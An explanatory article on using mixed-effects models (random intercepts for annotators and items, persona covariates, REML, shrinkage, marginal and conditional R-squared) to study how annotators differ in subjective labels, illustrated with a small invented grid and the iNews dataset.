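# Random intercepts and persona covariates: modelling how annotators differ in subjective labels

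## Subjective labels and the people who give them

Many AI systems learn from subjective labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, what emotion a passage expresses, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Annotators are the people who assign these labels, and items are the things they label. Annotators disagree, partly because some consistently find nearly everything more upsetting or more offensive than others do. A mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for such stable differences, can estimate them in two ways. It can give each annotator a personal baseline, called a random intercept, based on that person's own ratings. Or it can predict the baseline from recorded traits such as age or personality, called persona covariates.

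In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call a task subjective when it has several plausible labels and no single valid answer. Better instructions can remove some disagreements, such as whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" is a place or an organisation, because the project can write down a rule. No such rule settles whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech, because people who understand the sentence still disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

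Developers collect subjective labels because they want models to make the same judgements at scale. They use emotion labels to train classifiers that sort text by feeling, and offensiveness labels to train filters that keep abusive material away from users. They use choices between pairs of answers, known as preference data, to steer how chatbots respond.

### What a vote or an average hides

Most projects ask several annotators to label each item and then reduce their answers to a single label. For categories this is usually the majority's choice, and for a numerical scale it is often the mean. A mean of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 could come from four people who all answered 4, or from two who answered 1 and two who answered 7.

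Some projects keep the share of votes for each label, which is better but still loses information. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) gives an example with three annotators. In one version, the first marks a passage as both fear and anticipation, the second marks fear, and the third marks no emotion. In another, two annotators mark fear and the third marks anticipation. In both versions, fear gets two votes out of three and anticipation gets one, so a majority vote returns "fear". The vote shares don't show that one reader saw both emotions in the first version, while different readers saw them in the second.

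A model trained on such labels learns the majority's view. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) raises this problem for hate speech detection, and Khurana and colleagues raise it for the preference training of chatbots.

The main reason to keep every individual rating is that the ratings cannot be recovered from their mean. Öhman and colleagues also want projects to keep a persistent anonymous code for each annotator, and to record a blank separately from a considered "no emotion". BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with 5 to 30 ratings for each English text, includes the individual ratings but no persistent codes, so the researchers could not use it to study any annotator's rating habits.

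Aggregation can be useful. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, trained emotion classifiers on Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and found that hard yes-or-no labels can give the best F1, a common accuracy score, while vote shares gave predictions closer to the real spread of human judgement. Also, not every rating reflects a perspective worth preserving. They needed the individual records to notice that one of their three annotators had given an emotion to only 184 of 1,677 sentences, which they attributed to limited engagement with the task rather than a different reading of the book.

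### Why two people rate one headline differently

Two readers, Ann and Dev, rate how stirred up a news post about a hospital strike makes them, from 1 (calm) to 7 (very worked up). Ann answers 5 and Dev answers 3. Ann may give higher ratings than Dev to everything. Or the topic may have affected her more because her sister is a nurse, and the two would agree on most other posts. Or Dev may have been distracted by the radio, and would have answered 5 on another morning.

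The two numbers are consistent with all of these explanations, which have different consequences. A habit affects every item, so a few dozen ratings will reveal it. A reaction to a topic is just as real but affects only some items. A distraction is temporary and doesn't reflect what Dev thinks.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw the same distinctions for criminal sentencing. If two judges sentence the same ten defendants, one judge may be harsher on average (level noise), the two may rank the cases differently (pattern noise), and either may decide differently on a bad day (occasion noise). They think pattern noise is often the largest source. They want to reduce all three, because a sentence should not depend on the judge.

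That last step does not carry over to subjective labels, because a person who is stirred by a strike is not making an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat an annotator's own interpretation of an item as a personal truth, and distinguish it from stable habits and from passing noise such as fatigue. They also count the item's ambiguity as a source of disagreement. The same person may label a remark like "Oh, that's just perfect" differently on two occasions because the words give too little information.

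Habits are easy to find in real data. In GoEmotions, a dataset for which 82 annotators chose among 27 emotions and "neutral", Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each annotator picked with the number others picked for the same texts. Among the 76 annotators with at least 100 such comparisons, the middle half picked between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more labels per text than the others. One annotator picked almost two more. Passing noise is also fairly common. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses around a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

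### Four annotators and four posts

With more ratings, we can begin to tell the explanations apart. Suppose that Ann, Dev and two others, Ben and Cara, all rate the same four posts. This is a crossed design, in which each annotator rates many items and several annotators rate each item. The numbers are invented.

| | Flood | Hospital strike | Football defeat | Celebrity wedding | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
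| Ann | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Column mean | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The row means describe the annotators. Ann sits one point above the overall mean of 4.0 and Dev one point below. The column means describe the posts, with the flood at the top and the wedding at the bottom. If nothing else were going on, every rating would equal the overall mean plus the annotator's shift plus the post's shift. For Ann and the strike that makes 4.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 5.5. She gave 5, so −0.5 remains. The same subtraction for all sixteen cells gives this:

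| What remains | Flood | Hospital strike | Football defeat | Celebrity wedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Ben | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Dev | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Ann rates every post exactly two points higher than Dev and their remainders match, so their disagreement about the strike comes entirely from their different baselines.

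Two cells stand out, both at +2. Cara, who usually gives low numbers, gave the football defeat a 5 because she supports the losing side. Ben meant to give the strike a 3, but his phone rang and he clicked 7. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only the invented back-story distinguishes them. HELM's *Analysis of Variance* (2008), a teaching workbook, has the same problem with factory operators and machines. With only one observation for each pairing, it cannot measure variation within a cell, so it cannot check whether a particular operator and a particular machine interact. Detecting Ben's slip would likewise require him to rate the strike post again. The residual, which is what remains after removing the annotator and item baselines, therefore mixes personal reactions with momentary noise. Some writers merge the two by definition. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies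 Kahneman's scheme to cancer radiotherapy, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

Ben's slip also distorts his baseline. If he had clicked 3, as he intended, his row mean would be 3.5 instead of 4.5. Over fifty posts, the same slip would change his mean by less than a tenth of a point.

### Fixed effects, random effects and persona covariates

A mixed-effects model does the same job as the row and column means, but for thousands of ratings at once. It combines fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a coefficient that the model assumes is the same for the whole population, such as the change in ratings with each decade of age. A random effect varies from one person or item to the next, and the model treats the individual values as draws from a distribution whose spread it estimates. Ann's +1 and Dev's −1 are rough versions of random intercepts. In *Analysis of variance*, the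 statistician Andrew Gelman counted five conflicting definitions of fixed and random effects, so it helps to check which one a writer is using.

Posts get random intercepts too. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial built around ratings of faces, explains that conclusions may not generalize beyond the faces in the study if the model treats only participants as random, or beyond the participants if it treats only faces as random.

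Persona covariates enter the model as fixed effects. Suppose that Ann is 68 and Dev is 24, and that older readers tend to give higher ratings. Age then predicts part of the gap between them, as it would for any two people of those ages, even before they had rated anything. But everyone who shares Ann's recorded traits gets the same predicted baseline, however they actually rate. A random intercept is specific to Ann, but the model can estimate it only once she has rated some posts.

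Anyone who builds or uses such a dataset therefore needs to know whether annotators' traits are enough, or whether each person's ratings must be linked across items. Collecting traits takes only one questionnaire per person, but estimating personal baselines requires the same people to rate many items under a code that the dataset keeps.

The Hemingway annotators give some reason to doubt that traits are enough to explain how annotators differ. All three were women in their mid-twenties, native speakers of English, and members of the same research group. Öhman and colleagues report that the two who labelled most of the book still chose the same primary emotion for only 42% of the sentences. Three people are too few to settle the matter, and these three also differed in upbringing and schooling, which a longer questionnaire might have recorded.

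### The iNews dataset

For the *iNews* dataset, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the United Kingdom to react to 2,899 Facebook posts from major British news outlets. Annotators rated their own response on scales from 1 to 7 for valence (how negative or positive they felt), arousal (how calm or stirred up they felt) and dominance (how much in control they felt). They also named discrete emotions and said how relevant the post was to them and how likely they were to share it. Hu and Collier recorded each annotator's demographics, personality, trust in the media and news habits. They estimate that this persona information explains 15.2% of the variance in the ratings.

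Each post has 5.18 ratings on average, for a total of about 15,000, or about 50 per person. The public release contains 12,276 of these ratings because Hu and Collier held some back for a shared task. The persona answers are available only in a version that requires permission.

In *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, a study of food labels, all 398 participants scored the same 20 products. The iNews design is also crossed but far from complete, with ratings for fewer than 2% of the possible annotator-post pairs. If the posts were assigned at random, two annotators would have about one post in common. Simple means can mislead in such sparse data. An iNews annotator with a high mean may have a high baseline, or may have been given fifty alarming posts. A post's mean likewise depends on who rated it. In the small grid, the strike (4.5) ranks above the football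 (3.5). If only Cara and Dev had rated the strike and only Ann and Cara the football, the strike's mean would be 3.0 and the football's 4.5, reversing their order.

Hu and Collier report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 for valence and 0.145 for arousal. Alpha measures agreement by comparing how much ratings of the same item differ with how much they would differ if all the ratings were shuffled across items. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. At 0.145, two people's arousal ratings of the same post differ about 85% as much as two ratings picked at random from all posts. People agree much more on whether the news is good or bad than on how much it stirs them.

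Alpha can be low even when annotators are careful. For numerical scales, it is usually computed from squared differences between ratings. In the four-by-four grid, the average squared difference is 4.0 between two ratings of the same post and 5.87 between any two ratings, so alpha is 1 − 4.0/5.87, or 0.32. Subtracting each annotator's baseline shift from their ratings raises alpha to 0.49 without changing how any annotator ranks the posts. Alpha also falls when the items differ little from one another. The 0.145 for arousal could therefore come from annotators who have very different baselines but would rank the posts alike, from annotators who are stirred by different posts, from noise, or from posts that are all about equally stirring. Separating these explanations requires a model that estimates the baselines of annotators and posts together.

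## Fitting a model with annotator and item intercepts

The model writes each rating as a sum. For the rating that annotator i gives to item j:

yᵢⱼ = μ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here y is the rating and μ (mu) is the overall mean, the expected rating from an average annotator on an average item. The x terms are the annotator's k persona covariates. Each coefficient β (beta) is the change in the expected rating when its covariate rises by one unit. The annotator intercept aᵢ shifts all of one person's ratings, the item intercept bⱼ shifts all ratings of one item, and the residual eᵢⱼ affects only one rating. The model treats the two intercepts and the residual as independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. Their variances are τ² (tau squared) for annotators, ω² (omega squared) for items and σ² (sigma squared) for residuals.

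In the four-by-four grid, Ann's baseline was one point above the mean. Suppose the mean age is 46 and each year of age adds 0.02 to the expected rating. Ann is 68, so her age accounts for 0.44 of that point and her intercept is the remaining 0.56. Without age in the model, her intercept would be the full 1.0. The annotator intercept is the part of an annotator's baseline that the covariates don't predict, so its variance depends on which covariates the model includes.

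All of Ann's ratings share the same intercept, so the model does not treat fifty ratings from her as fifty independent pieces of evidence. The residual still mixes personal reactions to particular items with momentary noise. Adding a term for each annotator-item pair would not separate the two in iNews, which has only one rating per pair. As *Disaggregating level-specific effects in cross-classified multilevel models* points out, that term is then completely confounded with the residual.

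### Four specifications

Hu and Collier fitted their models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. In its formulas, the outcome stands to the left of the tilde and the predictors to the right. The 1 stands for the overall mean, and `(1 | item)` gives each item a random intercept. Four versions of the model are useful for annotation data:

```
rating ~ 1 + (1 | item)
rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator)
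rating ~ persona + (1 | item)
rating ~ persona + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator)
```

Here `persona` stands for a list of covariates, such as `age + gender + income`. The first version measures only how much items differ. The second adds the differences between annotators, whatever their cause. The third replaces the annotator intercepts with recorded traits. It treats one person's ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the coefficients look more certain than they are. The fourth is the full equation above. Hu and Collier fitted all four to the arousal ratings in iNews, with 47 persona covariates, and compared the share of variance each explained (R-squared).

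### Preparing the data

The software needs a long table with one row per rating. Four rows from the grid would look like this:

| rating | annotator | item | age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Ann | flood | 68 |
| 5 | Ann | strike | 68 |
| 5 | Dev | flood | 24 |
| 3 | Dev | strike | 24 |

An annotator's traits, such as age, are the same on every row they labelled. The full iNews table has about 15,000 rows, but only 291 people for estimating the effect of age.

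Each annotator needs one unique code across the whole dataset. Projects often hand out items in batches. If the codes restart with each batch, the model treats different people with the same code as one annotator. If a returning annotator gets a new code, the model splits that person's ratings between two annotators. Before fitting models with annotator and item intercepts to four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, deleted every annotator code that came with conflicting traits. They accepted that this might remove a few people who had moved up an age group during the project, because it also removed likely spammers. They could not model differences between batches because none of the four datasets records which batch an item belonged to.

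A categorical trait with four categories needs three coefficients, each comparing one category with a reference category. When Maurer and colleagues reproduced an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, four traits took up 16 coefficients: two for gender, three for race, nine for age group and two for education. The 47 iNews covariates would need 188 coefficients if each had five categories, for 291 people. Treating an ordered trait as a number requires only one coefficient but assumes equal steps between the answers.

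The analyst must also decide how to handle small categories. In iNews, political leaning has three real answers (118 people in the centre, 84 on the right, 82 on the left) and seven entries that read "DATA EXPIRED". If the column is left as it is, the model will treat "DATA EXPIRED" as a political leaning and estimate a coefficient for it. Maurer and colleagues removed annotators with missing answers and merged the rarer combinations of race into one multiracial category. They acknowledge that merging oversimplifies complex identities, and that a refusal to answer can itself be informative.

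Numerical covariates should be centred by subtracting the mean. If age enters the model in raw years, μ describes an annotator aged zero. Centring makes it describe an annotator of average age and leaves the age coefficient unchanged. Covariates on different scales, such as income in pounds and personality from 1 to 5, can also have coefficients of very different sizes. Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2015), in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using lme4*, report that poorly scaled or centred data are the most common cause of trouble when users fit these models. Dividing each covariate by its standard deviation usually solves the scaling problem.

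A single coefficient for a covariate that varies from rating to rating, such as the relevance scores in iNews, blends three possible effects. People who find everything relevant may have high arousal in general, posts that most people find relevant may be more stirring, and a person may react more to posts that relate to their own life. *Disaggregating level-specific effects* recommends separating these effects by subtracting the annotator's mean and the item's mean from each value, and entering the two means as separate predictors. Age doesn't need this treatment because it is the same in all of a person's rows.

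### Why REML corrects for estimated coefficients

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable. It tends to underestimate variances, as the grid illustrates. The four annotators' means were 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.0, and their squared deviations from the overall mean of 4.0 add up to 2.5. Maximum likelihood would divide by four, giving 0.63. But the 4.0 was calculated from the same four means, so it is probably closer to them than the true population mean is. Dividing by three instead gives 0.83 and corrects for this on average.

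Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) extends this correction to any number of coefficients. Maximum likelihood estimates the variances as if the coefficients were known to equal their best-fitting values. REML instead integrates the likelihood over all possible values of the coefficients. Bates and colleagues show that this changes the divisor in the residual variance estimate from n to n − p, where n is the number of ratings and p is the number of coefficients, including the overall mean.

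With 15,000 ratings and about fifty coefficients, REML's correction to the residual variance is negligible. Its correction to the annotator variance is larger, because the persona coefficients are fitted to only 291 people. Suppose that each of the 47 covariates used one coefficient and that every annotator's baseline were known exactly. Counting the intercept, maximum likelihood would divide by 291 and REML by 291 − 48 = 243, so maximum likelihood would make the annotator variance about a sixth too small. The covariates would then appear to explain more of the variation between annotators than they do.

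REML likelihoods are not comparable between models with different covariates, because each one integrates over a different set of coefficients. Comparing the likelihoods of the second and fourth specifications therefore requires refitting both with ordinary maximum likelihood.

### Shrinkage of an annotator's baseline

To fit the model, lme4 tries different values for the variances. For each set of values, it finds the coefficients and intercepts that minimise the squared residuals plus a penalty for large intercepts. It then scores the result and repeats the process until the score stops improving. The penalty comes from assuming that the intercepts are normally distributed around zero, which makes extreme values improbable.

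The estimate for one annotator is easy to derive if we treat everything else as known. Take Ann's n ratings, subtract the overall mean, her persona prediction and the item intercepts, and call the average of what remains d, her mean deviation. Her estimated intercept a is the value that minimises

n(d − a)²/σ² + a²/τ²

The first part grows as a moves away from her ratings, and the second grows as a moves away from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(d − a)/σ² = a/τ², and solving for a gives

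a = [nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)] × d

The fraction in brackets is always below one, so the estimate is always closer to zero than her own mean deviation. This is shrinkage. With an invented annotator variance of 0.5 and residual variance of 1.5, it works out as follows for someone whose ratings average one point above expectation:

| Ratings | Fraction | Estimated intercept | Remaining standard deviation |
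|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 25 / (25 + 1.5) = 0.94 | +0.94 | 0.17 |

The average of three ratings could easily be a point too high by chance, so the model halves the deviation. An average of fifty is much less likely to be that far off, so the model keeps most of the deviation. The last column gives the uncertainty about the person's true intercept, the square root of τ²σ²/(nτ² + σ²). Item intercepts shrink by the same rule, and the intercept of an iNews post with five ratings shrinks more than that of an annotator with fifty unless posts differ from one another much more than annotators do.

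Persona covariates change the value that an annotator's estimated baseline shrinks towards. With three ratings and no covariates, Ann's baseline shrinks from +1.0 to +0.5. If the model includes age, it shrinks towards the +0.44 expected of a 68-year-old, giving 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.72. (The 0.5 would actually be slightly lower, because age explains some of the annotator variance.) Covariates therefore matter most for people who have rated very little, which is relevant to predicting their future labels.

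### One dummy variable per annotator

An older way to handle annotators is to give each one a dummy variable, a column that is 1 on that person's rows and 0 elsewhere. For 291 annotators this adds 290 coefficients, while a random intercept adds only one variance. The dummy coefficients do not shrink, so someone with three ratings gets the full one-point deviation. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, add that dummies cannot support predictions for a new individual, whereas a random intercept model can, because it treats that individual as another draw from an estimated population.

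Annotator dummies have the advantage of making no assumption about how baselines are distributed, or about whether annotators with high baselines tended to receive a particular kind of item. They are a reasonable choice when the question is only about items, such as whether photographs of victims raise arousal.

A model with a dummy for each annotator cannot estimate the effect of a persona trait. Ann's age is 68 on all of her rows and Dev's is 24 on all of his, so the age column is exactly 68 times Ann's dummy plus 24 times Dev's dummy, and so on for the other annotators. Their ratings differ by two points. An age coefficient of zero would leave all 2 points to the dummies, a coefficient of 0.02 would explain 0.88 and leave 1.12, and a coefficient of 0.1 would explain 4.4 and leave −2.4. All three versions predict the same ratings, so the data cannot determine the age coefficient, and the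 software has to drop a column to return an answer.

The random intercept resolves this through its penalty, which pulls the fit toward the age coefficient that leaves the smallest leftover intercepts across the 291 people. This requires assuming that those leftovers are unrelated to age. If older annotators also watch more television news, and the covariates do not include viewing habits, the age coefficient will include part of the effect of viewing. Interactions between a trait and a feature of the item, such as whether older people react more to crime stories, can be estimated even with annotator dummies, because the combination varies across one person's rows.

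### Ordinal, binary and categorical labels

So far the model has treated a rating from 1 to 7 as a quantity that could take any value. It may predict 7.4, and it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A cumulative model drops both assumptions. It supposes that the annotator has a continuous reaction, built from the same persona, annotator and item terms, and that six thresholds cut this reaction into seven answers. For answer m, with threshold cₘ,

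P(rating ≤ m) = Φ(cₘ − βx − a − b)

where βx is the sum of the covariates times their coefficients and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit version, and replacing Φ with the logistic curve gives the logit version. A high annotator intercept moves the whole reaction upwards, so more of it falls above each threshold. The thresholds can sit at any distance from one another, and they take over the role of μ.

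Binary labels need only one threshold. The usual choice is a logistic model, in which the sum predicts the log-odds of a label such as "offensive". In lme4 the function changes from `lmer` to `glmer`:

```
glmer(offensive ~ persona + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator), family = binomial)
```

An annotator's intercept now shifts the log-odds of flagging a comment, so its effect on the probability depends on the comment. An annotator whose intercept is one unit above average has a 73% chance of flagging a comment that an average annotator flags half the time. For a mild comment that the average annotator flags 1.8% of the time, the same intercept raises the chance to only 4.7%. The model also doesn't estimate a residual variance, because the logistic curve fixes it at π²/3, about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. The annotator and item variances are therefore meaningful only relative to that number.

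Maurer and colleagues compared a linear (Gaussian) model with a cumulative probit model on POPQUORN, where annotators rated offensiveness from 1 to 5. They fitted each model with three settings of a prior that pushes weak coefficients towards zero. After standardisation, the coefficients from any two of the six models correlated at more than 0.91. This supports using the simpler linear model to see which effects are large. It is weaker support for any single coefficient, since two sets of several hundred estimates can correlate at 0.91 and still differ on a borderline one. Maurer and colleagues ran the comparison on only one of their four datasets and assumed that the result would hold for the rest.

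The distribution of the ratings is a better basis than a general rule for choosing between a linear and an ordinal model. iNews arousal ratings are roughly bell-shaped, with 4 the most common answer, so a linear model suits them. For the question about sharing the post, 54.5% of the answers were "very unlikely". A linear model would describe that concentration at one end badly, so an ordinal model is safer.

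Labels without an order, such as a choice among eight emotions, need a separate intercept for each annotator on each label. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, built such a model for judgements of whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The model adds each annotator's tendency towards each of the three labels to a neural network's scores before turning the scores into probabilities. For judgements on a continuous slider, they gave each annotator two random terms, one for leaning high or low and one for preferring the ends of the scale to the middle. A single intercept would miss the second tendency, which can differ greatly between annotators with the same average rating.

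### Random slopes

A random intercept assumes that Ann exceeds Dev by the same amount on every post. A random slope lets annotators also differ in how strongly they respond to a feature of the item. If `politics` marks political posts, the formula becomes:

```
rating ~ politics + (1 + politics | annotator) + (1 | item)
```

The coefficient for `politics` is now the average response, and each annotator's own response can differ from it. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a study that measured 18 people's reaction times over ten days, mostly after short nights of sleep. Reactions slowed by 10.5 milliseconds per day on average, but individual slopes had a standard deviation of 5.9, so some people slowed far more than others.

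One slope adds two parameters, its variance and its correlation with the intercept. Five slopes would bring the annotator term from one parameter to 21. Getting enough ratings from each annotator is a bigger problem than the added parameters. Political stories make up 9.6% of iNews posts, so an annotator with fifty posts has seen about five political stories, and any estimate of that person's response to politics rests on those five. Items can also have slopes, for instance to let the difference between old and young readers vary by post, but five ratings per post give almost no information about that difference.

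Statisticians disagree about when to include random slopes. Harrison and colleagues cite work showing that assuming a common slope for people whose slopes differ can inflate false positives and false negatives, along with the resulting advice to include random slopes where possible. They also warn that random slopes need much more data. Maurer and colleagues had hundreds of predictors and found random slopes computationally infeasible.

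For sentence judgements, random slopes did not clearly improve on random intercepts. Gantt and colleagues compared models on a scale where 0 is the score of a trivial baseline and 1 is the best possible score without knowing who the annotator was. On the categorical data, with about 78 labels per annotator, random intercepts scored 1.15 and random slopes 1.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the test sentences had unfamiliar grammatical structures, slopes scored 0.82 and intercepts 1.05. They conclude that annotators differed mainly in how they used the response scale, but acknowledge that their network may have missed the features on which people disagreed. People may well differ more in what they respond to when reacting emotionally to news than when judging whether one sentence follows from another. For iNews, it makes sense to start with intercepts and add a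 slope only for a feature that each annotator has seen many times.

### Singular fits, few annotators and missing links

The most common warning from lme4 is that a fit is singular, meaning that some variance has been estimated as zero, or a correlation between intercept and slope as exactly 1 or −1. The help page for *isSingular*, the function that checks for this, explains that a singular fit can be the correct maximum of the likelihood, but that it often signals a model too complex for the data and can invalidate standard tests. It lists several remedies, from simplifying the model to adding a prior that keeps variances away from zero, and notes that experts have not agreed on one. If the annotator variance is estimated as zero, this is evidence that annotators share a baseline only if there were enough people and ratings to detect a difference.

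Small numbers of annotators cause this problem even when each has rated thousands of items. Harrison and colleagues recommend at least five groups for a random intercept, which is a lenient minimum. If baselines were normally distributed and we knew each annotator's exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the annotator variance with four annotators would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With 291 annotators, it would run from 15% below the estimate to 19% above it. For the three Hemingway annotators, dummy variables would be better.

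In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested how far chatbots encourage users' emotional attachment. They had a language model play four fictional users and gave each character a random intercept. These intercepts accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance in the overall score. They did not conclude that the character made no difference, because the standard deviation of the character intercepts was about 20% of the residual standard deviation, above the 15% threshold they had set in advance. They also cautioned that four characters provide little information for estimating a variance.

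The last problem does not always trigger a warning. Suppose that Ann and Ben rate one batch of posts and average 5, while Cara and Dev rate a different batch and average 3. The first batch may be more upsetting, or Ann and Ben may have higher baselines, and we cannot tell which from the ratings. The model still divides the two-point difference between annotators and posts according to the estimated variances, assuming that both pairs of annotators are random draws from one population and both batches of posts are random draws from another.

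Not every pair of annotators needs to share items. If Ben shares posts with Ann and also with Cara, he links the two. An analyst can check whether all annotators are linked by drawing a network that connects each annotator to the items they rated and counting the separate pieces. Maurer and colleagues reconstructed the batches in one of their datasets, a large collection of social media comments, by looking for items that shared the same set of annotators. In a dataset built that way, each batch is a separate piece of the network.

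Uneven assignment can produce misleading estimates even in a connected design. In another of the four datasets, comments full of slang and misspellings happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. The fitted model showed an interaction between religion and non-standard words, which Maurer and colleagues attribute to how the data were sampled. Random assignment prevents most such imbalances, and a few items that everyone rates will connect all the annotators. Hu and Collier had every iNews annotator rate three standard texts.

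## Reading marginal and conditional R-squared

A fitted model returns separate variances for annotators, items and the residual, all in squared rating points. R-squared converts them into shares of a total. Ordinary regression has a single R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. Mixed-effects models need at least two, because it is debatable whether a random intercept explains anything. Knowing that Ann rates a point above average helps us predict her next rating but doesn't explain why she rates high.

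Older measures compared the unexplained variance of two models, one with predictors and one without. Such a measure can be negative because of chance differences between the two fits, according to Rights and Sterba in *Quantifying Explained Variance in Multilevel Models*. In *R^2 for linear mixed effects models*, Lefcheck (2013) recalls that ecologists used these measures or compared models by AIC, which balances fit against the number of parameters but does not give a share of variance. Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2013), in *A general and simple method for obtaining R2*, proposed two measures that avoid chance differences between fits by taking every number from one fitted model.

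### The two formulas

The only new quantity is the variance of the fixed-effect predictions. For each row of the data, multiply the covariates by their coefficients and add up the products. The variance of these sums across all rows is V_f. With τ² for annotators, ω² for items and σ² for the residual, the measures are

marginal R² = V_f / (V_f + τ² + ω² + σ²)

conditional R² = (V_f + τ² + ω²) / (V_f + τ² + ω² + σ²)

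Suppose age is the only covariate, each year adds 0.02 to the expected rating, and annotators' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, so V_f is 0.09. If the other variances are 0.41 for annotators, 0.40 for items and 1.50 for the residual, the total including V_f is 2.40. Marginal R-squared is 0.09/2.40, or about 0.04, and conditional R-squared is (0.09 + 0.41 + 0.40)/2.40, or about 0.38.

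Marginal and conditional R-squared are named after two kinds of prediction. A marginal prediction for Ann uses only her age and averages over all the intercepts she might have. A conditional prediction also uses her own intercept and the post's. Rights and Sterba report that psychologists have mostly counted random effects as unexplained variance, while the practice of counting them as explained comes largely from biostatistics. Biostatisticians argue that people often differ greatly for reasons nobody has measured, so a low marginal value on its own can make a good model look poor. "Modelled variance" is a more neutral term than "explained variance" and avoids some of this disagreement.

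The intraclass correlation (ICC) for annotators has only τ² in the numerator. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, distinguish two versions. The adjusted ICC leaves V_f out of the denominator, which gives 0.41/2.31 = 0.177 in the age example. The unadjusted ICC keeps it, which gives 0.41/2.40 = 0.171. The gap widens as the covariates explain more variance, so anyone publishing an ICC should say which version it is.

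In a model with no covariates, the fixed part predicts the overall mean μ on every row. These predictions don't vary, so V_f is zero and so is marginal R-squared. Hu and Collier fitted such a model to iNews, with random intercepts for posts and annotators, and got a marginal R-squared of 0.000 and a conditional R-squared of 0.317. The marginal value would have been zero however much the annotators differed.

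### How the iNews variance divides

For arousal, a model with only item intercepts has a conditional R-squared of 0.131. Adding annotator intercepts raises it to 0.317, which leaves 0.683 of the variance in the residual. Hu and Collier do not report how the 0.317 divides between items and annotators. If the item share stays at 0.131, the annotator share is 0.317 − 0.131 = 0.186.

Shares are easier to picture in rating points. In Hu and Collier's pilot study, 20 people rated screenshots of ten posts, and their arousal ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42. If the main dataset has a similar spread, multiplying each share by 1.42² and taking the square root gives the last column:

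| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.131 | 0.51 |
| Annotators | 0.186 | 0.61 |
| Residual | 0.683 | 1.17 |

An annotator one standard deviation above average would therefore rate everything about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale.

The assumption about the item share is reasonable if Hu and Collier assigned posts at random. All the ratings of one post come from different people, so when the model has no annotator intercepts, most of the variation in baselines ends up in the residual. But if people with high baselines tended to receive the same posts, the item-only model would attribute part of their baseline to the posts, and 0.131 would be too high.

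Krippendorff's alpha offers a rough check. With random assignment, the squared difference between two ratings of the same post averages 2(τ² + σ²), and the squared difference between two ratings of different posts by different people averages 2(ω² + τ² + σ²). Alpha computed with squared differences is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, which simplifies to ω²/(ω² + τ² + σ²), the item share. Hu and Collier's alpha for arousal is 0.145, close to 0.131. Using 0.145 instead would make the annotator share 0.172. Anyone who fits the model can avoid the assumption, because lme4 prints the item and annotator variances separately.

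These shares help explain why people agree so little about arousal. About 79% of the variance among ratings of the same post is residual, a mixture of personal reactions and momentary noise. Annotators would still rank the posts differently if they had the same baseline, since removing the baseline differences would raise the item share only from 0.131 to 0.131/(0.131 + 0.683) = 0.16.

### What happens when news topic enters the model

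Hu and Collier also added features of the posts to a model with persona covariates and item intercepts. None of the models in this table has annotator intercepts, so the item share is conditional minus marginal R-squared.

| Covariates | Marginal | Conditional | Items | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.152 | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.714 |
| Persona and outlet | 0.166 | 0.287 | 0.121 | 0.713 |
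| Persona and topic | 0.217 | 0.283 | 0.066 | 0.717 |
| Persona and calibration | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.135 | 0.672 |

Adding topic to the model raises marginal R-squared by 0.065 and barely changes conditional R-squared. Posts about war and conflict have a mean arousal of 4.83, against 3.85 for arts and entertainment. Without topic, a war post's intercept includes that whole gap. Adding topic moves the gap into the fixed part, so the intercept describes only how the post differs from other war posts. The item share falls by half, and the fixed part gains almost exactly the amount that the item share loses.

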